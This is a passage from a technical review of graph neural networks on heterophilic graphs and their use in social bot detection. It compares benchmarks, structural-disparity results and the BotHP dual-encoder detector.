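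This largely reconciles the two sides. Zhu and colleagues were right that averaging a node's own features with its neighbours' is harmful under heterophily, but a standard GNN can avoid the harm by adding one term, without the rest of a specialised architecture.

The separate path does not explain the whole difference. The GCN of Platonov and colleagues also had residual connections, though simpler ones that add the previous representation unchanged, and it scored only 74% on Roman-empire. The learned matrix, depth or other settings must account for the rest. Luo and colleagues found that heterophilic graphs generally benefited from more rounds than homophilic ones, up to the ten they tried. In Roman-empire, extra rounds reach more of the surrounding text.

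### Studies from 2026

In *Beyond Fixed Features* (September 2026), Maji, Gaur and Durai tested whether these conclusions depend on the features. They rebuilt Roman-empire and Amazon-ratings from the original data and gave each graph several sets of features. One set came from fastText, which assigns each word a fixed list of numbers. Others came from language models such as BERT, which give a word different numbers depending on the sentence. The table shows results on Roman-empire in macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and counts all classes equally.

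| Model | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 65.1 | 64.3 |
| GCN with own features separate | 83.4 | 85.8 |
| GAT | 39.0 | 48.7 |
| GAT with own features separate | 83.5 | 87.8 |
| H2GCN | 75.3 | 84.1 |
| MLP | 53.4 | 76.3 |

The gain from replacing fastText with the better of two language models ranged from 2.4 points for the GCN with a separate path to 13.7 points for GAT. On Amazon-ratings, where the text consists of short product titles, the gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.8 points. The order of the GNNs stayed largely the same, and on Roman-empire, separating a node's own features from those of its neighbors still helped with every set of features. The separate path improved the GCN by 18 points with fastText and by 21 points with BERT.

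The MLP's result matters more for the dispute than the stable order. With fastText features the GCN beat the MLP by 12 points, but with BERT features it lost by 12 points. Whether the links seem to help or harm a GCN would therefore depend on the features. BERT features already reflect the words around each word, which are often its neighbours in the graph, so the links add less information.

Maji and colleagues acknowledge that two graphs cannot support a general theory, and that each combination of model and features had its own settings. Their plain GAT scored 39 on Roman-empire, while Platonov and colleagues' GAT reached 81% accuracy. The two scores measure different things, but a gap this large must come mostly from how each group built and trained the model.

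Ness and colleagues registered their plan before running the experiments and trained each model 30 times per dataset. On Roman-empire, Amazon-ratings and a citation graph with classes based on publication year, three specialised models (H2GCN, GPR-GNN and ACM-GCN) were not clearly better than a GCN, GraphSAGE or even an MLP. The study used fixed settings, mostly from published code, so the results show how the models perform as people commonly run them, and the best version of each might do better. By contrast, ACM-GCN had clearly led Luan and colleagues' comparison, which used the best ACM-GCN variant for each graph.

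In a recent specialised design, the neighbours of each node exchange information with one another before passing it on (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026). A node can then learn from accounts that share a neighbour with it, and can ignore those that seem unlike it. *Neighbourhood Transformer* reports the best accuracy on all ten graphs tested, five heterophilic and five homophilic. The model's lead on both kinds of graph suggests that it is stronger in general, but does not show that heterophily needs a special model.

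How good a new model looks also depends on the baselines it is compared with. *Learning Posterior Predictive Distributions for Node Classification from Synthetic Graph Priors* (2026) presents NodePFN, which trains only on artificial graphs and beat H2GCN, GPR-GNN and FAGCN on seven of nine datasets. GPR-GNN and FAGCN scored 42% and 44% on Amazon-ratings there, but two years earlier the tuned GCN of Luo, Shi and Wu had reached 54% on the dataset of that name.

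The benchmark critique has only partly changed practice. *Graph Representation Learning and Its Applications to Integer-valued Parameter Estimation* (November 2026) uses the five new graphs and the cleaned Chameleon and Squirrel, and adds residual connections to its baselines. *Full-Spectrum Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also uses the cleaned graphs, but keeps Texas and Wisconsin. *Graph Cascades* (2026) tests on Chameleon, Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, and reports 63% for ACM-GCN on Chameleon. No model in Platonov and colleagues' comparison exceeded 42% on the cleaned Chameleon, so *Graph Cascades* probably uses the version with duplicates.

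### How closely these graphs resemble graphs of hostile accounts

Most of the benchmark graphs contain words, products or web pages. The 27 graphs that Luan and colleagues use include none of the three main Twitter bot datasets. Tolokers and Questions are the closest to bot detection, because their nodes are accounts and one class consists of accounts that lost access (Tolokers) or left (Questions).

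Their published edge homophily and adjusted homophily are enough to work out whom these accounts link to. In the table, "flagged" means banned in Tolokers, deleted or blocked in Questions, and a bot in TwiBot-22.

| Graph | Flagged share of accounts | Flagged share of flagged accounts' neighbours | Flagged share of other accounts' neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolokers | 22% | 40% | 31% |
| Questions | 3% | 11% | 9% |
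| TwiBot-22, follower | 14% | 17% | 12% |
| TwiBot-22, following | 14% | 6% | 4% |

By this measure, the two benchmark graphs are quite similar to real bot graphs. In both, most neighbours of flagged accounts are ordinary accounts, but flagged accounts have slightly more flagged neighbours than ordinary accounts do. The nine-point gap in Tolokers is close to the gaps in TwiBot-20.

With gaps this small, the theory predicts little benefit from the links, especially in Questions. An account there has about six neighbours, and the formula for keeping its own features separate predicts that the links improve the separation between classes by about 0.1%. In practice, the GCN scored six points higher in ROC AUC than the model without links on Questions and eleven points higher on Tolokers.

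The number of links may be part of the explanation. The same calculation shows that deleted and blocked users in Questions have about three times as many links on average as active ones, and banned workers in Tolokers have nearly twice as many as others. Which neighbours a node has also seems to matter. When Platonov and colleagues gave an MLP each node's list of neighbours as extra features, it scored 76% on Questions and 79% on Tolokers, achieving most of the GCN's gain on Questions and over half of it on Tolokers. A bot detector could use both kinds of information even if the classes of an account's neighbours revealed almost nothing.

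The separate path, which helped greatly on Roman-empire, made almost no difference on these two graphs. Adding it to GAT, and to a graph transformer that attends only to neighbours, changed the scores by −0.7 to +0.1 points. Both models already had residual connections, which may have left little to gain. The large gains on word graphs are therefore weak evidence that a separate path will help as much in bot detection.

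The accounts in Tolokers and Questions also had no apparent reason to arrange their links to mislead a detector. Toloka workers are linked if they did the same task, and Yandex Q users if one answered the other's question. The flagged class in Questions includes both deleted and blocked accounts, and a user may delete an account for reasons unrelated to abuse. Each graph's links are the same in training and testing, so the scores do not measure how models perform when links change after training.

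## Results for individual nodes when one graph contains both patterns

A model's accuracy can vary widely between nodes in the same graph, which its overall score doesn't show. Ma and colleagues' theorem assumes that all nodes of a class draw their neighbours from the same mix, but in real graphs some nodes of a class have mostly neighbours of their own class and others have few such neighbours. A GNN trained on such a graph tends to learn the more common pattern and misclassify nodes with the other.

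### Why a mixture is harder than either pattern alone

Suppose one feature is 1 for every bot and 0 for every human. For a clumsy bot with 90% bot neighbours, the average over its neighbours is 0.9. For a camouflaged bot with 10% bot neighbours, it is 0.1, which is close to a typical human's average, even though both bots had the same feature value before averaging.

Now suppose half of the 100 bots on the example platform are clumsy and half are camouflaged. Every account still has ten links, so about 5.6% of a human's neighbours are bots. For bots as a whole the share is 50%, so by the degree threshold, an average over about five neighbours would be more informative than an account's own features. But five is the wrong number for both kinds of bot, because two neighbours are enough to tell a clumsy bot from a human, and it would take about 500 to tell a camouflaged one from a human.

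Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks*, study this problem with a random graph in which each of two classes contains a homophilic group and a heterophilic group. A node's features depend only on its class, so both groups of a class start with the same centre, $\mu_1$ for class 1 and $\mu_2$ for class 2. If a share $h$ of a class 1 group's neighbours belong to class 1, averaging neighbours' features moves the group's centre to $h\mu_1+(1-h)\mu_2$. The centres of two groups of the same class with shares $h$ and $h'$ therefore end up $|h-h'|\cdot\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert$ apart.

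The groups also move towards the wrong class. Say that homophilic nodes have 90% of their neighbours in their own class and heterophilic nodes 20%. On a scale where the centre of class 2 is 0 and that of class 1 is 1, the averages are:

| Group | Position after averaging |
|---|---|
| Class 2, homophilic | 0.1 |
| Class 1, heterophilic | 0.2 |
| Class 2, heterophilic | 0.8 |
| Class 1, homophilic | 0.9 |

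The classes now alternate along the scale, so no single boundary separates them. Two neighbours would be enough for averaging to help if the graph contained only the homophilic groups, and three would be enough if it contained only the heterophilic groups. Telling the homophilic nodes of class 1 from the heterophilic nodes of class 2 takes more than 100 neighbours, and even then the model needs several boundaries.

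Mao and colleagues checked this on artificial graphs of 500 nodes by fitting a linear classifier to the averaged features. In one case it reached 75% accuracy on a purely homophilic graph, 80% on a purely heterophilic one and 61% on a mixture of the two. On each of the nine mixtures, accuracy was below the average for the two corresponding pure graphs, and on four it was below both. They fitted and scored the classifier on the same nodes, so these figures measure how separable the classes are, not how well a model would classify new nodes.

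### Accuracy at different levels of node homophily

To see whether real graphs behave this way, Mao and colleagues grouped test nodes by node homophily and compared a GCN with two models that use only a node's own features. One was an ordinary MLP. The other was GLNN, an MLP trained to imitate a trained GCN's predictions, which makes it a stronger baseline. They used two mostly homophilic citation networks (PubMed and Ogbn-arxiv) and the two mostly heterophilic Wikipedia graphs (Chameleon and Squirrel). On all four, the GCN beat an MLP overall.

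*Simplifying Node Classification on Heterophilous Graphs with Compatible Label Propagation* (2022) had already made a similar comparison on two other graphs, Wiki and ACM. The table combines both sets of results.

| Graph | Nodes with low homophily | Nodes with high homophily |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed, Ogbn-arxiv | MLP and GLNN ahead from 0 to 0.4 | GCN ahead |
| Squirrel | GCN ahead | MLP and GLNN often ahead |
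| Chameleon | GCN ahead | GLNN often ahead, MLP behind |
| Wiki | MLP best up to 0.3 | GCN ahead from 0.7 |
| ACM | MLP best up to 0.6 | GCN ahead from 0.7 |

The GCN therefore does best on nodes that follow the graph's majority pattern. On the other nodes, it often does worse than the MLP, which does not use links. In the 2022 paper, the specialised heterophily models of the time did not beat the MLP on low-homophily nodes either. Their better overall scores came from high-homophily nodes.

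The evidence from the citation networks is stronger than that from the Wikipedia graphs, partly because Mao and colleagues used the versions of Chameleon and Squirrel that contain duplicate pages. Squirrel also has only 71 nodes with homophily above 0.5 out of 5,201, so a test set of a fifth of the nodes would contain about 14 of them. In the citation networks, 21% of the nodes in PubMed and 37% of those in Ogbn-arxiv belong to the minority pattern.

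Actor is an exception. Most of its nodes are heterophilic, yet the feature-only models beat the GCN on those nodes and did worse than it on the homophilic ones. Mao and colleagues do not explain this. A likely reason is that Actor's heterophilic nodes, though the majority, have no consistent neighbourhood pattern for a GNN to learn, as Ma and colleagues' measurements suggest.

*BSG4Bot* (2024), which presents a bot detector, applies the same test to a graph of accounts with an average node homophily of 0.65. The MLP did better than the GCN on accounts with a homophily below 0.5. This is the most direct evidence that the disparity affects bot detection, but where bots are rare, most accounts with low homophily are bots, so comparing accounts by homophily partly compares them by class. A GCN that calls too many accounts human would do badly on the low-homophily group even if all the bots had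 similar neighbourhoods.

### The two causes of error on minority nodes

Mao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on a GNN's error for a group of test nodes. The error is at most the error on the training nodes plus terms that grow with two quantities:

- The distance in aggregated features, meaning how far the group's averaged features are from those of the nearest training nodes. A model has little basis for classifying a node unlike any it has seen.
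- The difference in homophily between the group and the training nodes. Even when a test node and a training node have the same averaged features, they may belong to different classes if one got there through similar neighbours and the other through dissimilar ones.

Most training nodes follow the majority pattern, so the bound is looser for minority nodes. Adding labeled nodes reduces some of the bound's terms, but it doesn't reduce the term for the difference in homophily if the new nodes have the same homophily as the old ones. The bound covers a model that averages features once and classifies from the average alone, so it does not apply directly to a network that keeps a node's own features separate. A high upper bound also doesn't prove that the error is large.

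*On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a different proof. It predicts worse results for nodes that are more heterophilic than a homophilic training graph, and for nodes that are more homophilic than a heterophilic one.

Mao and colleagues scored each test node on real graphs by how much it differed from the closest training node, adding the distance in aggregated features to the difference in homophily. They divided the nodes into five equal groups by score. For five GNNs on the four main graphs, accuracy fell clearly as the score rose. Accuracy was less closely related to either quantity alone, and in several cases it showed no clear trend across the three lowest groups. A platform could not use this score to predict its detector's mistakes, because calculating a node's homophily requires its true label.

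They also added cross-class links among only a subset of Cora's test nodes, retraining the GCN each time. Those nodes' homophily fell from 0.65 after 100 links to 0.19 after 900, and the GCN's accuracy on them fell too. Adding such links only among the training nodes also lowered test accuracy. Ma and colleagues had added the same kind of links across all of Cora and found that the GCN's accuracy recovered, so the harm here seems to come from the mismatch between training and test nodes.

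On Squirrel, adding same-class links to only one side also reduced accuracy. This conflicts with Ness and colleagues' finding that more homophily always helped a trained model. The duplicate pages may explain the conflict, because new links would make their shared lists of neighbours differ.

### Training on one pattern and testing on the other

In their most severe test, Mao and colleagues trained models only on majority nodes and tested them only on minority nodes. The table shows accuracy in per cent. GCNII is a deep GNN that adds a node's original features back in every round. EERM is a training method that favours predictions that hold under varied conditions. For Squirrel, Mao and colleagues lowered the cut-off for homophilic nodes to 0.4 to get enough of these nodes.

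| Graph | GCN, random split | GCN | MLP | GLNN | GCNII | GCNII with EERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 89.2 | 51.0 | 68.4 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| Ogbn-arxiv | 73.0 | 34.9 | 33.2 | 35.9 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| Cora | 87.5 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 54.1 | 55.3 | 70.9 |
| CiteSeer | 77.3 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 47.2 | 46.5 | 51.1 |
| Squirrel | 58.1 | 32.1 | 24.6 | 31.5 | 37.2 | 44.3 |
| Chameleon | 75.1 | 43.4 | 34.8 | 47.0 | 41.3 | 48.6 |

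The GCN lost between 26 and 38 points compared with a random split. Part of this loss may arise because the minority nodes are harder for any model, not because the pattern changed. It is fairer to compare the GCN with the MLP on the same nodes, where the GCN was far behind only on PubMed. It was level with the MLP on Cora and ahead on the Wikipedia graphs.

GCNII beat the GCN on five of the six graphs. Mao and colleagues found that, in an ordinary random split, deeper networks do better mainly on minority nodes and slightly worse on majority nodes. They attribute this to larger neighbourhoods, where the difference in homophily between minority nodes and training nodes is smaller. Deeper networks may be less useful for finding rare bots, because almost every account two steps from a bot is human.

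A platform can unintentionally create the same kind of shift by training a detector on clumsy bots, which are easy to find and label, and then using it on camouflaged ones. In the one-feature example, the training bots average 0.9 and the humans about 0.06, so the detector learns to flag accounts with high averages and classifies a camouflaged bot at 0.1 as human.

In the bound, the bot's distance in aggregated features is almost zero, since it lies close to many humans in the training data. The error comes entirely from the difference in homophily (0.10 for the bot and about 0.94 for the nearby humans). A check for unusual averages would therefore not catch the bot. Labelling some camouflaged bots would not help much if the model used only averages, but it would help if the model also kept the account's own feature, which is still 1 for the bot and 0 for the human. Detectors with two encoders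 rely on keeping this feature.

Shifts of this kind also occur without camouflage. *Alleviating Structural Distribution Shift in Graph Anomaly Detection* (2024) points out that homophily can differ between training and test data because of time and annotators' preferences about which cases to label, and finds that the size of the shift differs between abnormal and normal nodes. Mao and colleagues report an average difference of 0.36 between the homophily of the training and test sets in Facebook-100, a collection of social networks. Methods designed for changes between training and test data improved results there by only 0.12% on average.

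Researchers disagree about how well such methods work. *Leveraging Invariant Principle for Heterophilic Graph Structure Distribution Shifts* (2024) finds that earlier methods, which generate artificial training conditions, are ineffective against this shift on heterophilic graphs, and proposes grouping nodes by their estimated neighbourhood patterns instead. But EERM combined with GCNII was the best or close to the best on every graph in the table above, which suggests that the choice of network matters as much as the training method.

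### Differences among abnormal nodes

*Mitigating Homophily Disparity in Graph Anomaly Detection* separates the effect of homophily from that of class. It divides only the abnormal test nodes into quarters by homophily and measures how well a detector ranks each quarter above the normal nodes. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 100 for a perfect ranking and roughly the percentage of abnormal nodes for a random one. The table shows the AUPRC of the most homophilic quarter minus that of the least homophilic. The paper proposes SAGAD, and the other detectors are earlier GNN detectors.

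| Detector | Weibo | T-Finance (transactions) | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMNet | 27.3 | 58.7 | 47.1 | 0.5 |
| BWGNN | 44.9 | 86.6 | 56.7 | 0.4 |
| ConsisGAD | 55.0 | 89.3 | 39.5 | −0.1 |
| SAGAD | 35.3 | 70.2 | 46.9 | 7.1 |

Since no score exceeds 100, BWGNN and ConsisGAD scored at most 13 and 11, respectively, on the least homophilic quarter of the fraudulent accounts in T-Finance. A good overall score on T-Finance, such as ConsisGAD's 79.7, is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect the best-hidden fraudsters.

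SAGAD computes two versions of each node's features over several rounds, a low-pass version that smooths them towards its neighbours' and a high-pass version that stresses differences from them. A small network then sets the mixture of the two for each node, using the node's own features and a summary of selected neighbours. The selection favours neighbours whose features differ sharply across links, on the theory that these reveal camouflage. During training, an extra term in the loss pushes abnormal nodes towards the high-pass version.

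With 100 labelled nodes per graph, 20 of them abnormal, SAGAD's AUPRC averaged 47.9 over ten graphs. XGBGraph, a tree-based detector, averaged 42.9 and a GCN 29.3. SAGAD did not have the smallest gap between the top and bottom quarters on any of the four graphs in the table, although the paper reports that it improved all four quarters. On Yelp the gap grew because SAGAD raised the most homophilic quarter's score by 7.2 points. The older detectors did poorly on every quarter there, so a small gap can mean that a detector is equally bad on all of them.

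Most of SAGAD's advantage seems to come from having both versions of the features. On the seven graphs in its ablation, the low-pass version alone averaged 30.8 and the high-pass version alone 29.4. Simply joining the two gave 40.0, and the complete method gave 43.0. The better single version depended on the graph. On Amazon, where abnormal nodes have an average homophily of 0.10, the high-pass version scored 81.5 and the low-pass version 32.0. On T-Finance, where their average homophily is 0.54, the high-pass version scored 22.0 and the low-pass version 77.1.

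### Splitting evaluation data by homophily

If accuracy depends on a node's homophily, a model's score depends on which nodes are in the test set. Jami, Altstidl and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal*, measured this by randomly dividing graphs into four parts, 50 times, for nine combinations of model and graph. In all nine, accuracy was higher on test sets with higher average homophily. The relationship was strongest for APPNP, another multi-round GNN, on Cora, where accuracy rose by about 0.7 points for each 0.01 increase in the test set's homophily. Homophily explained 29% of the variation in accuracy there, but only 2% for GPR-GNN on Actor.

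Their proposed method, HpStrat, gives every part nearly the same spread of homophily and a similar balance of classes. It sorts nodes into ten bands of homophily, then assigns the nodes of each class within each band to the parts in turn. Jami and colleagues found that ordinary stratified splitting, which balances only the classes, did almost nothing to balance homophily.

They ranked three splitting methods on 15 graphs with seven GNNs by how much accuracy varied from part to part, from 1 for the least variation to 3 for the most. HpStrat's average rank was 1.49, compared with 2.20 for class-stratified splits and 2.31 for random ones, and it had the best rank on 13 graphs. The exceptions were Wisconsin and Actor, where most nodes fall into the lowest bands and leave little to balance. Four parts give only a rough estimate of variation, but repeating the comparison with six random seeds produced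 almost the same ranks.

The most accurate model changed with the splitting method on 8 of the 15 graphs. This calls for caution about small leads in published comparisons, though some of the changes may be chance, since any new split can reorder models with similar scores. The models also ran with fixed settings that were far from their best. The GCN scored 38% on Roman-empire, while Luo and colleagues' tuned version reached 91%.

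HpStrat makes scores more stable but does not show which nodes a model gets wrong. A detector that misses every camouflaged bot would miss about the same number in each part and receive a steady, possibly high, score. The method also makes the training and test sets resemble each other, whereas an operator can make them differ by changing a bot's links after training. Bot-detection studies would be more informative if they reported accuracy separately for bots with many and few bot neighbours and tested on a pattern that is rare or absent in the training data.

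## Detectors with two encoders, one that reads the graph and one that ignores it

A dual encoder runs two networks so that averaging over neighbours cannot dilute an account's own features. The graph-aware encoder aggregates information from the account's neighbours, the graph-agnostic encoder uses only the account's own features, and a further step combines their outputs. If a bot has surrounded itself with ordinary users, the detector may still identify it from its profile and posts.

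### Earlier models with separate encoders

In *AM-GCN*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2020) showed that a GCN, which combines features and links in a single average, can lose accuracy when only one of them is informative. They linked 900 nodes at random and gave each of three classes clearly different features. An MLP classified every test node correctly, but a GCN reached only 75.2%. In a second network, the features were random and most links stayed within a class. DeepWalk, which uses only the links, scored 100%, and the GCN scored 87%.

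The bot detectors below draw more on MVGE, a model trained without labels in *Multi-View Graph Representation Learning Beyond Homophily* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023). H2GCN keeps a node's own features separate within one network, but MVGE gives them their own encoder, which applies simple linear layers and learns by reconstructing the node's features. A second encoder, a GCN, learns by reconstructing averages of the features found along random walks from the node.

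The better encoder depended on the graph. Representations learned from averages classified nodes better on PubMed, a homophilic citation network, while own-feature representations worked better on Wisconsin, a heterophilic graph of web pages. Replacing the linear encoder with a second GCN lowered the scores, especially under strong heterophily. On an artificial graph with an edge homophily of 0.1, the own-feature task alone beat the full model, so adding a graph encoder can hurt performance when neighbours provide little information.

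MVGE had a third task, predicting which nodes share a link. At a homophily of 0.1, this task lowered accuracy on a graph with about four links per node and raised it on one with about eleven. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to a conflict between predicting links, which pushes linked nodes towards similar representations, and reconstructing features, which keeps dissimilar nodes apart.

### The two encoders of BotHP and their pre-training

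He and colleagues brought the design to bot detection in 2025 with BotHP. Its graph-aware encoder can be any existing graph-based detector, and they tried RGT and the network from BotRGCN. In each round, this encoder combines messages from the neighbours with the account's own previous representation, so it also has some access to the account's own features. The graph-agnostic encoder is a small two-layer network:

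$$h_i^{l} = W_1\,\sigma(W_0 x_i + b_0) + b_1$$

Here $x_i$ holds the account's features, the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. The graph-aware output for the same account is $h_i^{g}$.

Pre-training uses no labels, so it can include every account in the graph. This is valuable in TwiBot-20, where 95% of accounts have no label. Pre-training minimises the sum of four losses.

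**Neighbour-based reconstruction** trains the graph-aware encoder. BotHP picks a random set of accounts $V_m$, replaces their features with a learned placeholder, and tries to recover the originals from the neighbours. If $z_i^{g}$ is the reconstruction, the loss is the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_N = \frac{1}{|V_m|}\sum_{i \in V_m} \lVert x_i - z_i^{g}\rVert^2$$

The share of masked accounts rises during training, which makes the task gradually harder.

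Reconstructing a hidden feature from an account's neighbours favours homophily. On the example platform with 50 clumsy and 50 camouflaged bots, suppose one feature is 1 for bots and 0 for humans. A camouflaged bot typically has one bot among its ten neighbours. About 300 humans and 19 camouflaged bots have exactly one bot neighbour, so the best guess for the hidden feature of such an account is about 0.06. The encoder therefore learns to reconstruct the camouflaged bot as a human. The large reconstruction error would be a useful warning sign, and some anomaly detectors use such errors, but BotHP does not pass them to its classifier.

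**Ego-based reconstruction** trains the graph-agnostic encoder. BotHP randomly removes some of each account's features and recovers the full set from what remains, without using the account's neighbours. The loss is again the average squared error, this time over all accounts.

**The consistency loss** pulls the two representations of each account together. With the graph-aware outputs of all accounts as the rows of a matrix $H^g$, and the graph-agnostic outputs as the rows of $H^l$, it is

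$$\mathcal{L}_S = \lVert H^g - H^l \rVert^2 + \lVert H^{g\top}H^g - I\rVert^2 + \lVert H^{l\top}H^l - I\rVert^2$$

The first term is small when the two encoders agree. The other two make the columns within each matrix uncorrelated, so an encoder cannot make the first term small by giving every account the same output.

**Prototype-guided cluster discovery** addresses botnets whose members are far apart in the graph. BotHP joins the two representations of each account into one vector $h_i$, groups the accounts with a standard clustering method, and uses the centres of the groups as starting points for learned prototypes $c_j$. The degree to which account $i$ belongs to prototype $j$ is

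$$q_{ij} \propto \left(1 + \lVert h_i - c_j\rVert^2/\alpha\right)^{-(\alpha+1)/2}$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed setting and the values for each account add up to 1. BotHP then computes a sharper target, $p_{ij} \propto q_{ij}^2/f_j$, where $f_j$ is the total membership of prototype $j$, and trains the encoders to move $q$ towards $p$. With two equally large clusters, an account that belongs 60% to one and 40% to the other gets a target of 69% and 31%. Two bots with similar profiles and surroundings therefore move closer together even if no path of links joins them.

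Dividing by $f_j$ stops large clusters from absorbing small ones, which helps when bots are rare. It also pulls borderline accounts into the small clusters. If one cluster has a total membership of 900 and another of 100, an account split evenly between them gets a target membership of 90% in the smaller one. The loss doesn't refer to bots, so a prototype could equally represent people who share a language or a hobby.

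### Combining the two representations

Fine-tuning brings in the labels. BotHP gives each of an account's two representations a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The star stands for $g$ or $l$:

$$s_i^{*} = q^{\top}\tanh(W h_i^{*} + b), \qquad \alpha_i^{*} = \frac{e^{s_i^{*}}}{e^{s_i^{g}} + e^{s_i^{l}}}, \qquad u_i = \alpha_i^{g} h_i^{g} + \alpha_i^{l} h_i^{l}$$

The learned values $q$, $W$ and $b$ are the same for both representations and all accounts. A linear layer then classifies the account from $u_i$. AM-GCN had used the same formula, called attention fusion, to combine its three representations.

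In the simplest case, each representation is a single number. Let $h^g$ be the average feature of an account's neighbours and $h^l$ its own feature, and suppose training has produced $W = 2$, $b = -1$ and $q = 2$. A camouflaged bot has $h^g = 0.1$ and $h^l = 1$. Its scores are $2\tanh(-0.8) = -1.33$ and $2\tanh(1) = 1.52$, which give weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The fused value is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 1, or about 0.95. A bot that clusters openly with other bots has $h^g = 0.9$ and $h^l = 1$. Its scores are 1.33 and 1.52, its weights are 0.45 and 0.55, and its fused value is also about 0.95.

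| Account | Neighbours' average | Own feature | Weight on the graph-aware side | Fused value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly clustered bot | 0.90 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Bot with camouflaged links | 0.10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Clustered bot with a disguised profile | 0.90 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Bot with camouflaged links and a disguised profile | 0.10 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary human | 0.06 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
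| Human whose profile resembles a bot's | 0.06 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

An equal mixture would have given the camouflaged bot a score of 0.55, so the attention weights help to catch it. They also raise the score of the human with the unusual profile from 0.53 to 0.95, because that person's two numbers are almost the same as a camouflaged bot's. The detector misses a bot that hides in both ways.

BotHP's weights depend on how each representation scores by itself. BotHP does not compare the two representations or estimate how homophilic the account's neighbourhood is, so a low graph-aware weight does not show that the account is camouflaged. *CSC* (2026) models disagreement directly by training a small classifier on the gaps between the scores of its graph, text, profile and behaviour models. On TwiBot-22, this raised the F1 score for bots only from 59.53 to 59.56. Among the third of test accounts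 with the most disagreement (33,334 accounts), it corrected 96 decisions and made 38 correct ones wrong. These small gains suggest that disagreement between sources adds little once a detector has calibrated and combined their scores.

### Results on TwiBot-20 and MGTAB

He and colleagues ran every model five times on each dataset. All figures in the table are percentages. GraphMAE is an earlier method that pre-trains a single GNN by reconstructing masked features, and SEBot is a bot detector that learns by comparing several views of the graph.

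| Model | TwiBot-20 accuracy | TwiBot-20 F1 | MGTAB accuracy | MGTAB F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.45 | 85.75 | 88.03 | 75.01 |
| H2GCN | 86.46 | 88.01 | 89.27 | 80.07 |
| GraphMAE | 86.48 | 88.02 | 90.34 | 81.89 |
| RGT | 86.51 | 87.91 | 89.84 | 77.77 |
| SEBot | 87.23 | 88.71 | 90.54 | 82.45 |
| BotHP with RGT | 87.73 | 89.22 | 91.52 | 83.74 |

With RGT as its graph-aware encoder, BotHP was more accurate than RGT alone by 1.2 points on TwiBot-20 and 1.7 on MGTAB. With BotRGCN as the encoder, the gains were 1.3 and 1.5 points. Each test set contains a tenth of the labelled accounts, so the gains over RGT amount to about 14 accounts out of 1,180 and 17 out of 1,020. BotHP's accuracy varied by only about 0.15 points between runs, but that doesn't include the variation from which accounts end up in the test set, which is about one point either way for a single model. The difference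 between two models tested on the same accounts varies less than that.

BotHP's gain over RGT on MGTAB came mostly from finding more bots. BotHP caught 82% of them and RGT 69%, while the share of flagged accounts that really were bots was 86% for BotHP and 89% for RGT. Part of this difference may come from the threshold each model uses to call an account a bot, since H2GCN and GraphMAE each caught 81%. In *CSC*, the same scores on TwiBot-22 gave an F1 of 59.4 with a threshold chosen on validation data and 43.6 with the usual 0.5.

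TwiBot-20 has very few links for its size, about 228,000 for 230,000 accounts. He and colleagues therefore added links between accounts two steps apart to give the neighbour-based reconstruction more neighbours to use. They do not state whether the other models received the same links, so some of BotHP's advantage on this dataset could come from the denser graph.

Scores for the same model also differ between papers by more than BotHP's gain. A GCN on TwiBot-20 scored 77.5% in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, 79.5% in *CSC* and 83.5% in the BotHP paper. RGT's scores varied much less, with 86.3% in *CSC* and 86.5% in the BotHP paper. *RABot* (2026), which presents a detector that modifies the graph, reports 87.9% on TwiBot-20 and 91.2% on MGTAB. The strongest competitor it lists on TwiBot-20 is SEBot, at about 87.3%. That is below BotHP's published score, so the comparison does not settle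 whether RABot or BotHP is better.

*XHBot* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 94.7 on TwiBot-20 for a model with separate channels for similar neighbours, dissimilar neighbours and the account itself. That is more than five points above *BotHP*, *RABot* and *CSC*, which score between 88.3 and 89.2. It would be a large advance if it held under the setup the others use.

He and colleagues retrained the models on 10% to 100% of the training labels. BotHP was the most accurate at every size, and with 40% of the labels it was competitive with RGT. Pre-training probably explains this, because it lets BotHP learn from unlabelled accounts, while RGT learns only from labelled ones. The experiment does not separate the effect of pre-training from that of the second encoder.

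BotHP and RGT were also compared across ten communities of densely linked accounts in MGTAB, with training on the labels of one community and testing on each of the others. BotHP's average accuracy was 1.71 points higher than RGT's, almost the same as its 1.68-point lead in the ordinary test. The test communities were not entirely new to BotHP, because its pre-training had covered the features and links of all ten. A platform could also pre-train on its existing accounts, but the result is weaker evidence about bots that appear after pre-training.

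### Removing one part at a time

An ablation removes one part of a model to see what it contributes. The table gives accuracy for BotHP with RGT.

| Version | TwiBot-20 | MGTAB |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.73 | 91.52 |
| Without the graph-aware encoder | 85.59 | 87.26 |
| Without the graph-agnostic encoder | 86.84 | 90.69 |
| Without neighbour-based reconstruction | 87.24 | 90.17 |
| Without ego-based reconstruction | 87.35 | 90.75 |
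| Without the consistency loss | 87.18 | 90.41 |
| Without the prototypes | 87.10 | 90.85 |

He and colleagues conclude that the graph-agnostic encoder is particularly important in heterophilic networks, because removing it lowered accuracy by 0.89 points on TwiBot-20 (edge homophily 0.53) and by 0.83 points on MGTAB (0.92). But the 0.06-point difference is equivalent to less than one test account and is several times smaller than the variation between runs. The relative increase in errors was larger on MGTAB, at about 10%, compared with about 7% on TwiBot-20.

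The encoder seems to help on both datasets, since both losses are well above the variation between runs. But the contrast between the datasets is not evidence that the encoder counters camouflage. That contrast is also doubtful, because the two graphs score much closer together on a measure that corrects for chance (0.11 and 0.21, according to Ye and colleagues).

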